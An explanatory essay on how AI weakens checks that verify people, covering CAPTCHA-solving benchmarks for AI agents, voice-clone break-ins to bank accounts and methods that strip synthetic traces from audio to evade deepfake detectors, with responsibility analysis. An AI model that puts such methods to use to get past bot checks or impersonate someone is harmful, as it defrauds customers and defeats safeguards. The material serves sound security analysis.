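# Who is responsible when AI defeats the checks society uses to verify people

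## What do these checks prove, and who relies on them?

A check is any test an organisation uses to decide whether someone is human, or is the person they claim to be. Websites run checks to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk. Banks run them before they move money, governments before they pay a benefit or issue a licence, and a court may need one to settle who wrote a disputed letter. Engineers designed most of today's checks when computers could not read distorted text, copy a particular person's voice or produce a convincing video of a face. AI systems can now do all three. When a fake gets through, somebody bears the loss, and somebody has to repair or replace the check.

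The relying party, meaning the organisation that acts on the result of a check, cannot observe identity directly over a phone line or the internet. It observes a stand-in, such as a puzzle answer, the sound of a voice or a photograph of a passport, and infers what it needs to know from that. The inference works because the right person can supply the stand-in easily, while anyone else needs money, time or skill to produce it.

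Economists call this signalling, and usually trace the idea to Michael Spence's 1973 work. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an article about hiring and entrepreneurship, states that a job candidate's signal is credible to the extent that different people need different amounts of knowledge and effort to produce it. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to websites, where security depends on making automated access cost more than it yields. They add that ordinary users must be able to supply the stand-in without much trouble, which means an attacker can try to get it too.

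### Five kinds of check

A CAPTCHA is an online puzzle or behavioural test meant to distinguish people from programs. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) gives the common definition of a test that people can solve easily and that a computer can easily generate and mark but not easily solve. A typical use is to stop bots from collecting free email accounts, according to *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* in Communications of the ACM. Some newer versions show no puzzle and instead score the visitor's browser and behaviour in the background. A pass is evidence only that a human took part, which is also true when a spammer pays workers to solve the puzzles.

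Voice recognition has a narrower purpose, which is to check that the caller is one particular person. The software compares the caller's speech with a voiceprint, a stored mathematical description of the customer's voice, and scores how similar the two are. A bank might use it on its phone line instead of asking customers for their mother's maiden name.

People who open a bank account from home usually have to pass a document and face check. The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie. Software looks for signs of forgery in the document and compares the selfie with the photograph printed on it. That comparison proves little alone, because anyone can find a picture of somebody else's face. So the check normally includes a liveness test, which looks for evidence that a living person, and not a picture or recording, is in front of the camera. CITeR (2025),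 a research centre for identification technology, teaches biometrics as a combination of comparison and liveness, and quotes the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who wrote in 2001 that "it is 'liveness', not secrecy, that counts."

Stylometry identifies or confirms an author from measurable writing habits, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of small words like "of" and "while". A university might compare a suspicious essay with the student's earlier work. The check treats these habits as a stand-in for the writer's identity. Writers barely notice them, and other people find them tiring to imitate for long.

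Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to one real person, ideally without revealing which person. The organiser of an online poll could use it to limit each person to one vote. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell University, proposed one such system with colleagues in 2020. It creates a private credential from documents people already have, such as a driving licence. The credential limits how many accounts a person can hold, but Juels told Communications of the ACM that the system does not ensure that the user, and not an AI, is behind the account's activity.

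### When a check deters

A check does not have to be unbeatable. It has to make faking a bad business. Motoyama and colleagues put this in terms of profit: a CAPTCHA has succeeded if the attacker's revenue cannot cover the cost of solving it. The condition is easy to write down for any check. Let *c* be the cost of one attempt, *p* the chance that the relying party accepts it, and *V* what a successful fake is worth to the attacker. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/*p* of them on average to get one success, so each success costs *c*/*p*. The check deters when

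*c* / *p* > *V*.

In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to price AI attacks on CAPTCHAs, multiplying the average cost of a model call by the expected number of calls. For example, suppose an account is worth $20 to a criminal.

| Cost per attempt | Chance of acceptance | Cost per success | Result per account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5.00 | 10% | $50.00 | loses $30.00 |
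| $5.00 | 50% | $10.00 | gains $10.00 |
| $0.10 | 10% | $1.00 | gains $19.00 |
| $0.10 | 50% | $0.20 | gains $19.80 |

The check works in the first row, even though one fake in ten gets through. In the last row it no longer works, and the cost of getting a fake through has fallen by a factor of 250. I expect people to overlook the two middle rows.

Cheaper attempts or more convincing fakes can defeat the check on their own. If an attempt costs ten cents, the relying party would have to accept fewer than 0.5% of fakes to deter attackers again.

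Limiting retries does not by itself raise the attacker's expected cost per success. If a site ends the session after *k* attempts, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and Wang and colleagues give the expected number of attempts as that probability divided by *p*. Expected spending divided by the chance of success is therefore still *c*/*p*, whatever the limit. A limit helps when the attacker has to pay to start again, for example for a new phone number, or when the attacker wants one particular account and the bank locks it.

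The relying party can also lower *V*. Motoyama and colleagues assume that a spam email earns about $0.00001 and a solved CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent, so a new account breaks even after about 100 messages. If the provider shuts spammers down before then, even a cheap CAPTCHA is sufficient. All of this assumes that the attacker wants money, but a stalker or an intelligence service may pay far more for an account than it would sell for.

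### What the error rates leave out

It would be a mistake to read the published error rate of a voice or face check as *p*.

Both are biometric systems, which recognise people by their bodies or behaviour. They accept a sample when its similarity to the stored reference passes a threshold. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines two error rates. The false match rate is the probability that an impostor's sample matches, and the false non-match rate is the probability that the right person's sample fails to match. A stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second. Operators usually favour a low false match rate, since a genuine customer who fails can try again or use another method.

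For US government systems, the guidelines require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported the change from 1 in 1,000 when the guidelines were still a draft. But testers measure this rate with "zero-effort" impostors, strangers who don't try to imitate anyone, so it measures accidental resemblance. Temoshok and colleagues give this as a reason for restricting biometrics, writing that the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

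Systems need a separate test for deliberate fakes. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, has separate criteria for false accepts and impostor attacks in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024). NIST's guidelines recommend, but do not require, that a system accept fewer than 7% of the fakes an impostor presents to the sensor. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a random stranger has about a 0.1% chance of getting through in ten tries, while a forger facing a system that accepts 7% of fakes has about a 52% chance if the tries are independent. They probably are not, since a fake that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Even so, a bank that knows only the false match rate knows very little about how well its system stops forgers.

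The guidelines therefore allow a biometric only alongside a physical device, such as a security key, and prohibit voice comparison. The 7% figure also does not cover injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds false audio or video directly into the check, bypassing the sensor. NIST (2025) says its latest revision adds controls against these attacks and against forged media.

### A flaw in a product and a weakness in a class

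With some failures, it is obvious who should make the repair. The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term "class break" for a vulnerability that opens every system of a kind at once. In *Class Breaks* (2016), he compares picking a mechanical lock, which takes skill and time at every door, with finding a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks that lets one key card open them all. To an insurer, the design flaw would look more like a flood than a series of burglaries, because many losses could come at once. But the flaw is in a product, and attackers can exploit it only until someone fixes it.

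CAPTCHA services could once defeat a solving program by changing their puzzles. In December 2009 a blog reported a program that could solve puzzles from reCaptcha, a widely used CAPTCHA service. Motoyama and colleagues found that it solved 18% of the then-current puzzles. By late January 2010 reCaptcha had changed its images, and the program's author had not caught up. Such changes were effective because few solvers would last long enough to repay the money invested in them. The same researchers estimated that a $10,000 solver with 30% accuracy would have to run more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than hiring people at fifty cents per thousand puzzles.

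A general-purpose model changes this calculation. Wang and colleagues note that earlier attacks needed training data and designs specific to the task, whereas a model that handles both images and text can read an unfamiliar puzzle and its instructions together. The attacker has no specialised investment to lose, because a developer has already paid to build the model, usually for other purposes. The seller of the check also has no faulty code to patch. It can redesign the test or train a detector on the output of one cloning tool, and either may help for a while. But if the stand-in itself has become easy to fake, every product that depends on it is weaker, including those with no bugs.

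The effect reaches beyond security. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) study what happens when language models reduce the effort of writing in markets that had treated that effort as a signal of quality, as with job applications and college essays. A good letter became easier to produce, though employers' application forms had no defect.

### One telephone call

Suppose a criminal finds a minute of a woman's speech in an online video, clones her voice and uses it to call her bank. The bank's software reports a match with her voiceprint. A clerk resets her password, and the criminal moves $8,000 out of her account.

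The criminal intended the theft. The developer, the company or group that built and released the cloning tool, probably never heard of this bank. If it released an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, it can no longer withdraw the tool or see who is using it. The check vendor sold the voice software and knows more than anyone about how it performs against clones. The bank, as the relying party, chose the check and decided how much access a match would give. A regulator sets the rules for banks and may or may not have addressed voice checks. The customer made none of these choices, though she may have ticked a box agreeing to the voiceprint.

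The question of who is responsible for the $8,000 is really several questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility is the broadest sense. Under the paper's suggested test, a cause is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The criminal's call passes that test, as do the cloning tool, the voice software, the bank's decision to trust it, and even the customer's video. The cloning tool counts even if another would have worked equally well. Because the test includes almost everyone involved, causation alone cannot settle who is responsible.

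People are to blame for doing something wrong or bad only if they are morally responsible for it, which normally requires control and knowledge. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, Duff (2009) imagines a guest who breaks a valuable vase because a running child has knocked him into it. The guest helped to cause the breakage, but he is not to blame. A bank is in a similar position if it adopted voice recognition before anyone could foresee convincing voice clones, but not if it kept using it after repeated warnings.

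Remedial responsibility is the duty to put a bad situation right, and it can fall on someone who is not to blame. After the call, the customer has lost $8,000 and the bank's other customers still depend on the same voice check. Blaming the criminal, who may be abroad and out of reach, fixes neither problem.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a loss, and it need not fall on whoever is responsible in the other senses. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, allows an exception: the law can hold one party vicariously responsible for what another did, even if the first party did nothing to cause it. A law could oblige the bank to refund the customer at once, whether or not the bank had been careless. A developer may owe the customer nothing in law, even if most people would condemn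 its conduct.

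## Can a CAPTCHA still tell people from machines?

The computer scientists who formally defined the CAPTCHA were prepared for programs to pass it one day. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) started from the difficulty that nobody can prove a program will never pass a test that people pass, since the human brain, viewed as a machine, already runs such a program. So they borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time, then show that an attacker would have to do so to break the code. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced factoring with an unsolved AI problem, such as reading distorted words.

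Their definition requires that at least a share α of people pass the test with probability above β, and that any program that passes with probability above η can be used to solve a hard AI problem. "Hard" means only that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree a solution is difficult to find. The test's code must also be public, so that its security cannot depend on keeping the code secret.

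The authors called the result a win-win because either nobody breaks the CAPTCHA and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They added that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually.

The CAPTCHA's inventors described its defeat in advance and counted it as progress, which weakens the complaint that AI "broke" it. A site that still relied on distorted words in 2020 had had seventeen years' notice. But when a CAPTCHA is defeated, AI researchers and the companies that sell their models gain from the solved problem, while the site owner loses protection.

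The 2003 paper's remedy for a broken CAPTCHA is for the site owner to switch to another unsolved problem. Visitors answer a CAPTCHA within moments, so breaking it later does not undo the protection it already gave, whereas an old encrypted message can still be read if someone later breaks the encryption. Switching worked for reCaptcha in 2010, before general-purpose models could read unfamiliar puzzles.

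Repetition can also help. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring it to pass two puzzles in a row cuts that to 1%. People make mistakes too, so the paper proposes setting *m* puzzles and accepting anyone who passes more than *k* of them. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly as 1/(β − η)², where β is the success rate of people and η that of the best program, so halving the gap between them means about four times as many puzzles. Adding puzzles no longer helps once programs do as well as people.

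### From distorted words to background scores

Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type warped letters. *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, made this work useful by having visitors transcribe words from old books that software had failed to read. Once programs could read distorted text, services switched to photographs and asked visitors to pick out the squares with motorcycles or crosswalks.

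In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) adapted a publicly available object-recognition model using about 14,000 labelled pictures. It solved 100% of the image puzzles in Google's reCAPTCHA v2, where earlier programs had managed 68–71%. The 100% figure doesn't mean that it got every picture right, and in two of the experiments it had to work through about 19 puzzles on average before Google's system let it in. The researchers found no significant difference between the number of puzzles people and the program had to solve. They also found that the system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, so the pictures were only part of the check.

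reCAPTCHA v3 has no puzzle at all, only a background score between 0 and 1 for each visit. Ousat and colleagues looked for four major bot-detection services on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites. They found at least one on 35,786 sites, and 67% of those used v3.

A background score hardly counts as a CAPTCHA under the 2003 definition. Google does not publish how it computes the score, and an attacker who defeats it does not advance AI research by faking a convincing browsing history.

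### What HLL measured

Many sites still show puzzles, at least as a fallback. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents handle them in *HLL* (short for Humanity's Last Line of Verification). An agent here is a model that looks at the page, clicks or drags, checks what changed and repeats this until it submits an answer or runs out of steps or time.

The ten puzzle families involve typing out distorted text, solving logic and arithmetic problems, picking pictures by category, choosing the patch that completes an image, dragging a slider or a jigsaw piece into place, clicking photographs or icons in a given order, swapping tiles to restore a picture, and rearranging a small board until five pieces line up. Every family appeared on a plain page and on a page cluttered with irrelevant content. Five also had a harder version. For eight families, the researchers added a check on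 how the agent had reached its answer.

| Model | Plain page (10 families) | Cluttered page (10) | Hard version (5) | Answer only (8) | Answer and process (same 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
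| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

The hard column understates the effect of difficulty because it covers only five families. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 98% on the plain versions of those five and around 36 percentage points less on the harder versions.

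The process check lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores far more. It requires that drags show continuous movement, that clicks not land in suspiciously regular positions, and that each move on a board be legal. The model's score fell from 96.5% to zero on restoring tiles and from about 98% to 10% on the slider, but only from 63% to 60% on the board puzzle.

So the model usually found the right answer, but its clicks and drags often did not pass for a person's. This gap may help keep CAPTCHAs useful, though probably not for long. Some of it may come from the software that moves the pointer, which an engineer could change without a better model. Ousat and colleagues cite older programs that were trained to imitate human pointer movements and beat reCAPTCHA v3's score more than 97% of the time under simplified conditions.

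HLL's published scores also cover only models, so they do not show how many people the process rules would reject. The 45.0% figure is not a pass rate for real websites, because Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce the full bot detection of a commercial service. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, since GPT-5.4's score on the slider rose from 68.5% to 100% when the page became more cluttered.

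The models in HLL were all available by the end of April 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. The best process-checked score today is probably higher than 45.0%, but it is hard to guess by how much. Scores on older puzzles have changed quickly.

### Two earlier benchmarks, and a new set of puzzles

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) tested AI agents in a live browser on puzzles from a collection of 225, covering 20 types. People solved 93.3%. The best agent, running OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and the next best solved 25.0%. Each agent attempted only one puzzle of each type, so a single puzzle could shift its score noticeably. The o3 run cost $66.40, or roughly $8 per success if it solved eight of twenty puzzles.

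*COGNITION*, published that December by Wang and colleagues, reused puzzles from this collection without a browser. Each picture and its instruction went directly to a model, and the reply was compared with a stored answer. Across 18 puzzle types, GPT-5 scored 59.4% with the original instructions and 60.7% with improved ones. For the types that models handled well, GPT-5's expected cost per success was under ten cents.

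The rise from 40.0% in May to 60.7% in December is not simply progress, because the tests differed. An agent in a browser has to find the puzzle, operate it and notice when it has finished, while *COGNITION* required only the answer. Wang and colleagues argue that tools cannot help a model that misreads the picture, so their result is an upper limit on how well an agent could do. HLL's process check shows how far below that limit an agent can fall.

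*COGNITION* shows more clearly which puzzles still worked. The researchers considered eleven puzzle types broken, meaning the average success rate was above 40%. Six types stayed below 20%, including counting dice, placing a dot precisely and clicking icons in order. The researchers then redesigned an easy puzzle to be more like these six. Visitors originally had to choose the picture with the right animal, but now they had to click on each of the animal's visible eyes. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to zero.

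Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed the redesigned puzzle 23.3% of the time. At that rate, it would pass at least once in three independent tries about 55% of the time, which is a poor result for a defence. Ordered clicking may not have lasted as a defence either. GPT-5 passed it 10% of the time in *COGNITION*, while Claude Opus 4.6 later passed 55.5% of the time with icons and 96.5% with photographs in HLL. The comparison is rough because the puzzles differ.

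Only two of the nine models in Open CaptchaWorld ever solved a grid puzzle called Bingo, and o3 was not one of them. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models were solving it 80–90% of the time by February 2026.

Liu and colleagues responded with 27 new families of CAPTCHA that rely on skills such as tracking motion, interpreting shadows and dragging precisely. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average, and the best model solved 5.9%. But the researchers kept a family only if Gemini 3 Flash had failed it more than 70% of the time in a pilot, so low scores for similar models were partly a result of that selection. The result shows that designers can still find tasks that people do much better than models, but it gives little indication of how long that will last. This uncertainty is one reason for interest in Google's QR-code and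 hand-gesture challenges and in personhood credentials.

### People had already set a price

If 98.8% of people can solve a puzzle, an attacker can also pay one of them to solve it. Motoyama and colleagues traced this business to a 2006 advertisement for a full-time CAPTCHA solver, which drew bids of around one cent per puzzle. Retailers then set up websites that took puzzles from customers and passed them to low-paid workers. By 2010, customers could buy a thousand solutions for as little as $1.

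The trade in solved CAPTCHAs survived the move to behavioural tests. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) puts the price at $1 to $4 per thousand solved and explains that these tests do not tie a pass to the browser that requested it. Ousat and colleagues found prices between $0.10 and $5.00 across seven services, some of which appear to use software instead of workers. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 in every one of 100 trials. Their success rate averaged 23% against v3, probably because a pass obtained elsewhere carries little of the history that Google scores.

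At $4 per thousand answers, each success costs about half a cent if a quarter of the answers are wrong. A puzzle deters an attacker only when the cost per success exceeds the value of what it protects (*c*/*p* > *V*), so since about 2010 a visible puzzle has been too weak to protect anything worth more than a cent or so to an attacker. A general-purpose model that charges several cents per success is more expensive.

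In assigning blame, it matters that a developer whose model can solve picture puzzles did not remove a strong protection, because workers were already selling a way round it. AI agents add the ability to open the page, pass the check and fill in the form without a specially written script. Developers have some control over whether their agents do this. When Ousat and colleagues asked Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to log in to their protected test sites, it declined every time under its safety policy, while other agents tried to log in.

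### Who loses when the puzzle fails?

Site owners get the fake accounts, spam and scraping that the check was supposed to stop. They also face credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on many sites. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that do this, in which 85% of the targeted organisations had bot detection in place. Making the puzzles harder can also drive customers away. Motoyama and colleagues quote earlier researchers' anecdotal evidence that even fairly simple puzzles can lose a site a substantial number of customers, though good measurements were scarce.

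For people who run surveys, the damage can be harder to see, though it was obvious in a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Von Ahn and colleagues describe how students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT used programs to stuff the poll with votes. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

A modest number of fakes in an ordinary survey would be less obvious. Suppose 5% of real respondents hold some unusual opinion, and 10% of the responses come from programs that answer yes or no at random. The survey's result will be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, nearly double the true figure. Collecting more responses will not reduce this error if the share of fakes stays the same. A CAPTCHA that costs half a cent to solve will not keep the programs out if the survey pays a dollar per response.

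CAPTCHAs take up ordinary users' time and sometimes block their access altogether. Plesner and colleagues point out that background scoring can lock out people with too little browsing history to pass as human. Sites often send these people back to the image puzzles, which programs can solve.

Disabled users have the most to lose from each CAPTCHA redesign. The 2003 paper warned that colour-blind people might do badly on tests that depend on colour. Audio puzzles gave blind users an alternative, but researchers then built programs that solved up to 71% of them. Plesner and colleagues link that success to reCAPTCHA's current limit on how many audio puzzles one person can solve. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people disproportionately and call for alternative formats, but their own new puzzles require fine visual judgement and accurate dragging, which would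 be hard for someone with low vision or a tremor. Such a person might reasonably want an AI agent to fill in the form for them, and a CAPTCHA that works as intended would block the agent.

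## Can a voice still prove who is calling?

Verifying a caller's voice on a bank's phone line is harder than running a CAPTCHA, because the check has to identify one particular customer, usually from a few seconds of poor-quality audio.

### From a phrase to a score

To enrol their voice with Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments service, people phone and repeat the phrase "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*. A member of staff then confirms the enrolment. Software converts the recordings into a long list of numbers, called a voiceprint. Lists made from one person's recordings are similar to each other and unlike those made from other people's.

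On a later call, the software makes a new list from the caller's speech and compares it with the stored one. A common measure is cosine similarity. If *u* is the stored list and *v* the new one, the score is

*s* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The bank accepts the caller if *s* reaches a threshold, which engineers set by scoring many pairs of recordings from different people and raising the bar until only a tiny share of strangers pass, often 1 in 10,000.

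Lloyds Bank has told its customers that a voice is unique, like a fingerprint. Even if that is true, the check could still fail, because it also relies on a voice being hard for anyone else to reproduce. Setting the match threshold using strangers' voices doesn't test this, and a cloning tool copies the features that the software measures.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three open-source cloning tools on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They then tried the clones on a speaker-recognition model set to admit one stranger in 10,000. The clones passed 43%, 56% and 83% of the time, depending on the tool. Their average scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold strict enough to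 stop most clones from the best tool would therefore also turn away many real customers. The researchers trained the recognition model themselves, so a bank's own system might do better or worse.

Twenty minutes of speech is hard to find for most private individuals, but newer tools need much less. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement at a few seconds, and Starling Bank's *AI voice cloning scams could catch millions out* (2024) puts it at three. Neither figure comes from a test against a bank's voice check. The clone itself is now a minor expense. Hong and colleagues list one commercial service at about $0.73 per speaker, so most of an attacker's spending now goes on getting the victim's personal details and, at some banks, the victim's phone.

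### Reporters call their own banks

The first well-known failure involved a human mimic, not AI. In May 2017 the BBC reported that Joe Simmons had entered the HSBC account of his non-identical twin, the reporter Dan Simmons, by imitating his voice. HSBC's system rejected him seven times and accepted him on the eighth. He could see balances and recent transactions, and the system offered him a transfer between accounts, but he could not withdraw money. A researcher on the same programme deliberately failed 20 times in 12 minutes, and the system kept allowing new attempts. By comparison, the US guidelines from NIST require a delay after five failures in a row, or ten if the system also tests for fakes.

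The BBC's article also mentioned Lyrebird, a start-up working on copying a voice from a few minutes of speech. Its co-founder said the technology undoubtedly had "implications" for voice identification, and gave that as one reason for not yet releasing it. So banks had public notice of voice cloning in 2017. HSBC said it would review its system's sensitivity, and it continued to enrol customers. The bank had half a million voice users at the time of the test, according to IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*, and more than 2.8 million about four years later.

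Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes how the reporter Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into a Lloyds account in February 2023. He made the clone for free by uploading about five minutes of his speech to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Lloyds rejected the clone several times. Cox then generated a longer passage, which made the rhythm more natural, and the bank accepted it along with his date of birth.

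Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reported that a Guardian Australia journalist did the same to Centrelink the next month with four minutes of audio. The journalist also needed a customer reference number. By then, about 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million Australian tax office customers had used voiceprints.

In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, the BBC's Shari Vahl describes using a clone of her voice, made from a radio interview, to get into her accounts at two more banks, Santander and Halifax, some time after September 2024. The clone worked through studio speakers and later through an ordinary iPad at her kitchen table. She called from her registered phone number, so a thief would have needed her unlocked phone.

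These tests prove that a clone can pass, but they are poor evidence of how often one does. Each reporter had clean recordings of a willing target and already knew the target's personal details, and newsrooms have little reason to run a story about a clone that failed. One partial exception is a Business Insider reporter's attempt to fool her own bank, which "almost worked", according to AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'*.

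None of the successful tests took money out of an account, but a list of recent transactions is still worth stealing. Vahl describes a woman who believed a fraudster when he claimed to be from her bank, because he knew what she had been spending.

### Detecting synthetic speech

Banks that compare callers with a voiceprint can add a second program to judge whether the speech is genuine. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) describes this combination. The second program depends on traces that synthesis leaves in the sound, such as small discontinuities in the wave or slightly distorted vowels.

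Forgers can remove the features that give fake audio away. In a peer-reviewed study from 2023, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner identified these features and wrote a program to strip them out. University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports that a single four-second attack on Amazon Connect's voice check succeeded 10% of the time, and that the rate rose to over 40% in less than thirty seconds. Attacks on some weaker systems succeeded 99% of the time within six attempts.

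A forger can also switch to a tool that the detector wasn't trained on. Hong and colleagues trained a detector with an equal error rate of 0.83% on fakes from familiar tools, meaning that at one setting it accepted 0.83% of fakes and rejected 0.83% of real speech. The rate was 24.84% on eight unfamiliar systems. The second test had only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Hong and colleagues also note that new speech generator designs appear monthly, while retraining a detector can take months or years.

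The phone line makes detection harder still, because it distorts real and fake speech alike. Delgado and colleagues at Microsoft had 80 people act out honest and fraudulent calls to a bank, using their own phones and cloning tools of their choice. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine callers, the best overall system caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. Vahl's use of an iPad may therefore have made her clone harder to detect.

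More recent detectors do better on recorded audio. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on more than 100,000 clips in several languages, many of which the organisers compressed or overlaid with noise. The winner had an equal error rate of 5.10%, compared with 42.6% for an older public model.

Podonos, a company that tests speech technology, runs a leaderboard for audio deepfake detectors and keeps the correct answers private. In its October 2026 release, the top detector classified 99.93% of clips correctly. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) reproduce the full results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for the winning company, but Podonos did the scoring.

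| Detector | Real speech flagged as fake | Fake speech missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (open source) | 0.4% | 58.6% |

The leader's error rate fell from 1.95% in May to 0.07% in October, so the defenders are improving. But a bank has reason to discount the top score, because the real speech comes from three public collections that a vendor may well have used in training, and vendors see their results before deciding whether to publish them. Podonos has also prepared telephone versions of the clips. Those results would matter most to a buyer who needs to protect a call centre, but Podonos had released none by October.

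When fakes are rare, even a good detector flags mostly genuine callers. HSBC's UK phone system has handled about 450,000 calls a week. If one in 10,000 were a clone, there would be 45 clones a week. At the rates Delgado and colleagues measured, a detector would catch between 34 and 40 of them, but it would also flag about 4,500 genuine customers. Staff would have to check all the flagged callers another way, and a bank that tires of doing so will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive.

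### HSBC's £249 million

The banks' best evidence for voice checks comes from HSBC UK. Around 2021 it said that Voice ID had protected almost £249 million of customers' money from telephone fraudsters in a year, while reported telephone banking fraud fell by half. Finextra's *HSBC's Voice ID prevents £249 million of attempted fraud* adds that the system had identified more than 43,000 fraudulent calls and protected £981 million since its launch. That average of almost £23,000 per call may be closer to what the accounts held than to what the callers would have stolen, but HSBC would have a respectable case even if the true saving were a tenth as large.

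Most of the fraudsters in the HSBC case probably used stolen personal details and their own voices rather than clones. A voiceprint is good at catching that kind of attack. HSBC also compared new callers with a library of known fraudsters' voiceprints. A criminal who plays a clone gets past this library too, because his own voice is never on the line.

Lloyds said in 2023 that it had not seen a synthetic voice used for fraud against its customers, and Santander later told Vahl that it had seen no fraud as a result of voice ID. Clone fraud against voiceprints may be rare, because tricking the customer directly is easier. But a bank would also struggle to notice it, because a successful clone looks like a genuine customer in its records. Speaking to the BBC in 2017, Vladimiro Sassone, a professor of cyber-security, asked how a victim could prove that a mimic or a program had made the call if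 the bank insists its system is perfect.

### The American ban

In NIST's guidelines of July 2025, Temoshok and colleagues write that voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used". This applies whichever vendor's detector a system uses. They require tests for fakes where a system compares faces, and recommend them for fingerprints and irises. They restrict biometrics in general partly because bodily characteristics are not secrets and can often be obtained online without the person's consent.

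The ban covers people signing in to US federal government systems over a network, except national security systems. Private organisations can choose whether to follow the guidelines, so an American bank can keep using voiceprints. The guidelines also do not bind HSBC in Britain or Centrelink in Australia. But they do make it harder for a bank to argue later that it had not been warned that voice authentication was weak, especially as OpenAI had urged organisations to phase it out in 2024.

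### Sellers leave, and one comes back

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its Connect Voice ID service on 20 May 2025 and scheduled support to end on 20 May 2026. Google removed its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025. Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, also reported that Microsoft was letting its product fade. Microsoft's retreat mattered more than the other two because the company had bought Nuance, which once held 80–90% of the market.

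Mitchell also gives business reasons for these withdrawals, so they may not reflect the industry's view of cloning alone: the products were marginal for such large companies, and they needed more hands-on support than those companies, Microsoft especially, like to give. Matt Smallman, a consultant whom Mitchell interviewed, said that Amazon's and Google's products had never fitted the market well, and that the risk to a seller's reputation from a break-in grew as synthetic speech became harder to detect. Another consultant, Simon Marchand, told Biometric Update that Amazon hadn't invested enough. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reported that customers could move their existing voiceprints to Pindrop, a specialist vendor, which would let them keep using voice checks.

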